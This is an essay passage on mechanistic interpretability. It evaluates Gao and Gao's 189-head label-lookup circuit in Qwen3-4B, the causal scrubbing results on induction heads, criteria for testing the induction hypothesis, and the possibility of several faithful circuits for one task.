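Gao and Gao's claim that one procedure handles few-shot labels also has to pass a keep-only test. They kept a chosen set of heads and the late MLPs in Qwen3-4B, and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. They started with 67 heads, added 12 by screening the remaining heads one by one, and later added 110 more through a search on prompts with ordinary words as labels. The final set had 189 of the model's 1,152 heads.

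The table shows the average margin in nats when the replacements come from another prompt with the same pair of labels. The figures are calculated from the differences Gao and Gao report.

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Labels `foo` and `bar` | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
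| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads keep 49 percent of the margin with one kind of label and 59 percent with the other. Replacing the remaining heads with averages instead raises these figures to 60 and 77 percent. Gao and Gao summarise the results as about 60 percent. Keeping a random set of heads does no better than keeping none, so the 79 heads do something that most others don't.

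These figures depend heavily on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the named set's margin with rare-word labels fell to −0.79 nats. Keeping a random set gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82. The heads' outputs on ordinary text differ so much from their outputs on the task that replacing about a thousand of them gives the late layers an input unlike anything they normally receive. The model then fails whichever heads are kept, so the test can't rank the sets, and the low margin isn't evidence that the circuit is useless.

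A subtler mistake nearly had the opposite effect. The prompts came in pairs with the same sentences but different labels, and the first version of the test took its replacement values from the other prompt in the pair. When the labels were `foo` and `bar`, those values carried information about the correct class, and the 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats. With properly matched replacements, they fell 0.28 nats short of it. When the labels were ordinary words, the same mistake injected the opposite pairing of classes and labels, so it didn't bias the results in a consistent direction.

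The result for 189 heads also needs careful interpretation. A faithful circuit does what the intact model does, but this one has more than twice the model's margin. The discarded late heads mostly worked against the correct answer. A complete account of the model's behaviour would have to include them, even though removing them improves performance.

The evidence for completeness is stronger. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao removed all 189 of the circuit's heads at the arrow and left the other 963 in place. This lowered the margin by 0.61 nats with `foo` and `bar`, compared with 0.60 for removing every head. With rare-word labels, both removals lowered it by 1.00 nats. The remaining heads evidently can't do the task without the circuit. However, this tests only one choice of $K$, the whole circuit, whereas the original criterion also covers every subset of it.

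Gao and Gao acknowledge that their account isn't minimal in the sense of having no spare heads, since the largest loss from removing any one head in Qwen was 0.14 nats. But under the weaker criterion above, a head counts if it matters once other heads have been removed. They haven't tested the heads against that criterion, and many of the 189 may well meet it.

All these tests replace heads only at the final arrow. The whole model runs as usual at every other token, including the label tokens, where it stores the class of each sentence. The keep-only results therefore support the second half of the account, in which the model reads the stored labels. The evidence for the storage comes from patching.

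The boundary also affects how complete the circuit appears. Gao and Gao screened 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 and found that 636 of them each changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats when removed at the arrow. Yet when they kept the first 79 heads and removed all the others in these layers, the margin fell by 0.16 to 0.29 nats, so hundreds of tiny effects add up to a noticeable one. Gao and Gao treat this early processing of the query as an input to the circuit. That is reasonable for a theory of how the model looks up labels, but a theory of how it does the whole task would have to include this processing.

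### Whether 189 heads are still a few

The 189 heads are about 16 percent of the model's heads. The circuit in GPT-2 small, a standard example of one that people can draw on a page, has 26 heads, or 18 percent. The sets that Gao and Gao found in the other two models are somewhat larger shares, with 122 of SmolLM3's 576 heads (21 percent) and 163 of Llama's 672 (24 percent). As a share of heads, the label lookup is therefore about as sparse as circuits usually are, although 189 heads is about seven times as many as the GPT-2 circuit has.

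A circuit's size is a poor measure of how complicated the explanation is. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. During training, different heads sometimes took over a role, and a circuit's size could change considerably, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

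Researchers can also train models to have smaller circuits. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, researchers pruned models to find the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. Bigger models trained to have sparser weights were more capable and had simpler circuits. Some of the complexity of a circuit in an ordinary model may therefore come from how the model was trained rather than from what the task requires.

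The claim that "a few circuits" explain in-context learning is more useful if it means a few kinds of component. The first 67 heads found in Qwen fill seven roles, such as storing classes, detecting repeats and copying labels, and the heads found later mostly fit the same roles. The later assignments are less certain because Gao and Gao based many of them on what the heads attend to, without a separate causal test of each head's role.

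Testing the circuit on new prompts shows more clearly what stays the same. When the prompts paired sentences about natural topics with invented labels, the heads that Gao and Gao had named before the last search matched the intact model. With ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, the same heads kept only about a quarter of the part of the margin that follows the examples (0.70 of 2.86 nats). The 110 added heads restored nearly all of it. This fits the last column of the table, where the procedure carries over but its heads may change. If a circuit is defined by its list of heads, the model has one circuit for invented labels such as `foo` and a partly different one for ordinary words such as "food".

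Gao and Gao also respond to an objection from a 2026 LessWrong post, *What if not circuits?*. As they describe it, the objection is that the word "circuit" conflates sparsity, localisability and modularity. A process is sparse if few components matter, localisable if one can identify where each step happens, and modular if its parts work largely independently of the rest of the model. None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, a process that used half the heads in one layer would be localisable but not sparse.

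The label lookup has each property to a different degree. Some steps are very concentrated. In Qwen, where heads in groups of four share keys and values, three of the 72 groups in layers 21 to 29 carry about half of the effect of exchanging the labels. Reading the labels, however, takes dozens of heads. Modularity looks weakest, since the heads that detect repeats in SmolLM3 also seem to have other functions, and removing them to disable one disturbs another. Gao and Gao again use their gain bound to explain the differences in sparsity, arguing that each step is as sparse as its required output allows.

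### How much the simple induction story explains

Adding heads until a circuit performs well makes the hypothesis larger and less specific. This trade-off appears even in the smallest circuit in this dispute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that replaces everything irrelevant under an explanation with values from another text. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should hardly get worse.

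*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Two of the second-layer heads looked like induction heads. The researchers tested them on text ending in a token after which induction tends to help. Running both heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The score for each hypothesis is the percentage of this 0.053 increase that it avoids.

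The simple hypothesis was the textbook circuit, in which one previous-token head supplies the keys, while the queries and values come straight from the tokens. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together, and kept adding to the hypothesis:

| What the hypothesis allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
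| All first-layer heads, with their average attention to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys that also use the token before those two | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three heads that find copies of the current token, treated as if they read the token itself | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The errors compound. In the first row, 51, 79 and 90 percent multiply to 36 percent, almost exactly the joint result, and the same is roughly true of the other rows. So an explanation can miss most of what is happening even when each part looks fairly good.

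Another version recovered 91 percent, slightly more than any in the table. It placed no restrictions on the previous-token head and the three copy-finding heads, so it specified less about what they do. The researchers preferred the more specific hypothesis that recovered 86 percent. At the extreme, a hypothesis that everything matters would recover 100 percent without explaining anything.

The exceptions in the last row suggest what a complete account would involve. The previous-token head often attends elsewhere after a quotation mark, "a" or "an", and when the current token is "to" or a full stop. Using these exceptions to separate typical from atypical tokens gained three percentage points.

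These scores aren't true fractions, since they can fall below zero for a bad hypothesis or exceed 100 percent by luck. They would also be lower on ordinary text, where induction is little help in predicting many tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether the standard account is mostly right but missing details, or covers only a small part of what the heads do.

The answer seems to depend on whether one asks about the algorithm or the components that implement it. The refinements leave the algorithm largely intact, since the heads still match an earlier context and copy what followed. But the textbook circuit uses one first-layer head, while the better hypotheses need contributions from all eight. If two induction heads in a sixteen-head model depend on that many others, the two-head circuit is unlikely to be a literal description of anything in a large model.

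### What would count against induction

Researchers can also describe almost any result as "induction" if they define matching and copying loosely enough. If a match can be a shared class or role, and the copied item can be an operation such as "add one", then what nearly every head that reads from the examples does counts as induction.

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that someone could show to be false. For a broad version of the induction hypothesis, two commitments would be enough:

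1. What the model attends to among the examples depends on how closely they match the current item. Changing which example matches should move the attention.
2. What the model reads at the matching position determines its answer. Changing the content there, without changing the match, should change the answer in the corresponding way.

The label lookup in Qwen passes both tests, because changing an example's class affects it mainly through the keys and swapping the labels affects it through the values. A head can pass even if it matches classes instead of words.

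FV heads seem to fail the first condition on the ambiguous prompts of Wang, Wang and colleagues, where the heads favoured informative examples whether or not these resembled the query. Off-by-one addition is harder to classify. The heads that Ye and colleagues found attend to whatever followed an earlier equals sign. Every example has an equals sign, so all the examples match equally well and matching doesn't help select among them. Calling this induction therefore adds little beyond the fact that the heads read the examples.

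Prompts with one obvious task may not require any selection, so the first condition is arguably too strict for them. But if they don't, they can't support the induction hypothesis either, so they are the wrong prompts for testing it.

High scores on repeated random tokens can't replace these conditions. In the GPT-2 small circuit for the sentence about Anna and Tom, *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes four heads that score in the top 10 percent for both matching and copying. The standard scores therefore put all four in one category, although they do different jobs. Two of them move a name to the output at the end of the sentence. The other two act at an earlier point, and their outputs reach the first pair only through another group of heads.

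Gao and Gao say that a model that does the task without the parts they consider unavoidable, such as a position that absorbs unused attention, would refute their account. This is a weak test, because they argue that softmax attention makes those parts necessary in any model that works this way. A model that answered correctly without using the classes stored at its label tokens would be a more serious problem for their account.

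### When several circuits pass the same tests

Even with a clear definition and a good score, a circuit may not be the only one. The toy model with heads A and B has two faithful circuits, {A} and {B}. A researcher who searches for the smallest faithful set will find one of them, perhaps by chance, and a colleague who finds the other may think they disagree about the mechanism. Testing for completeness reveals the problem in the toy case.

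*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for several circuits for the same task and penalised the search for reusing the same parts. It reports that a single task in a language model can have several structurally different circuits, each faithful, sparse and complete. It argues from this that researchers have wrongly assumed that each function has one, or nearly one, location in the model.

How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to predict or change a model's answers can use any circuit that does so reliably, and two different circuits needn't conflict. But counting a model's mechanisms requires knowing whether several circuits are real alternatives inside the model, as A and B are, or incomplete descriptions of one larger population. For example, if twenty readers drawn from ninety are enough for a good score, many different sets of twenty will be too.

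Finding the same heads in two searches doesn't establish a single mechanism, because the heads may run different procedures on different prompts. In Singh and colleagues' small network, for example, the same second-layer heads took part in copying a label and later in recalling it.

The number of lists of heads that researchers find is therefore weak evidence of the number of mechanisms. In Qwen3-4B, a search like the one in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* could look for a second set of heads that labels sentences as well as Gao and Gao's 189. In their removal test on the instruction-tuned model, the other 963 heads alone did no better than no heads at all, so the model is unlikely to have a working set at the final arrow that shares no heads with theirs. It could still have one that shares half.
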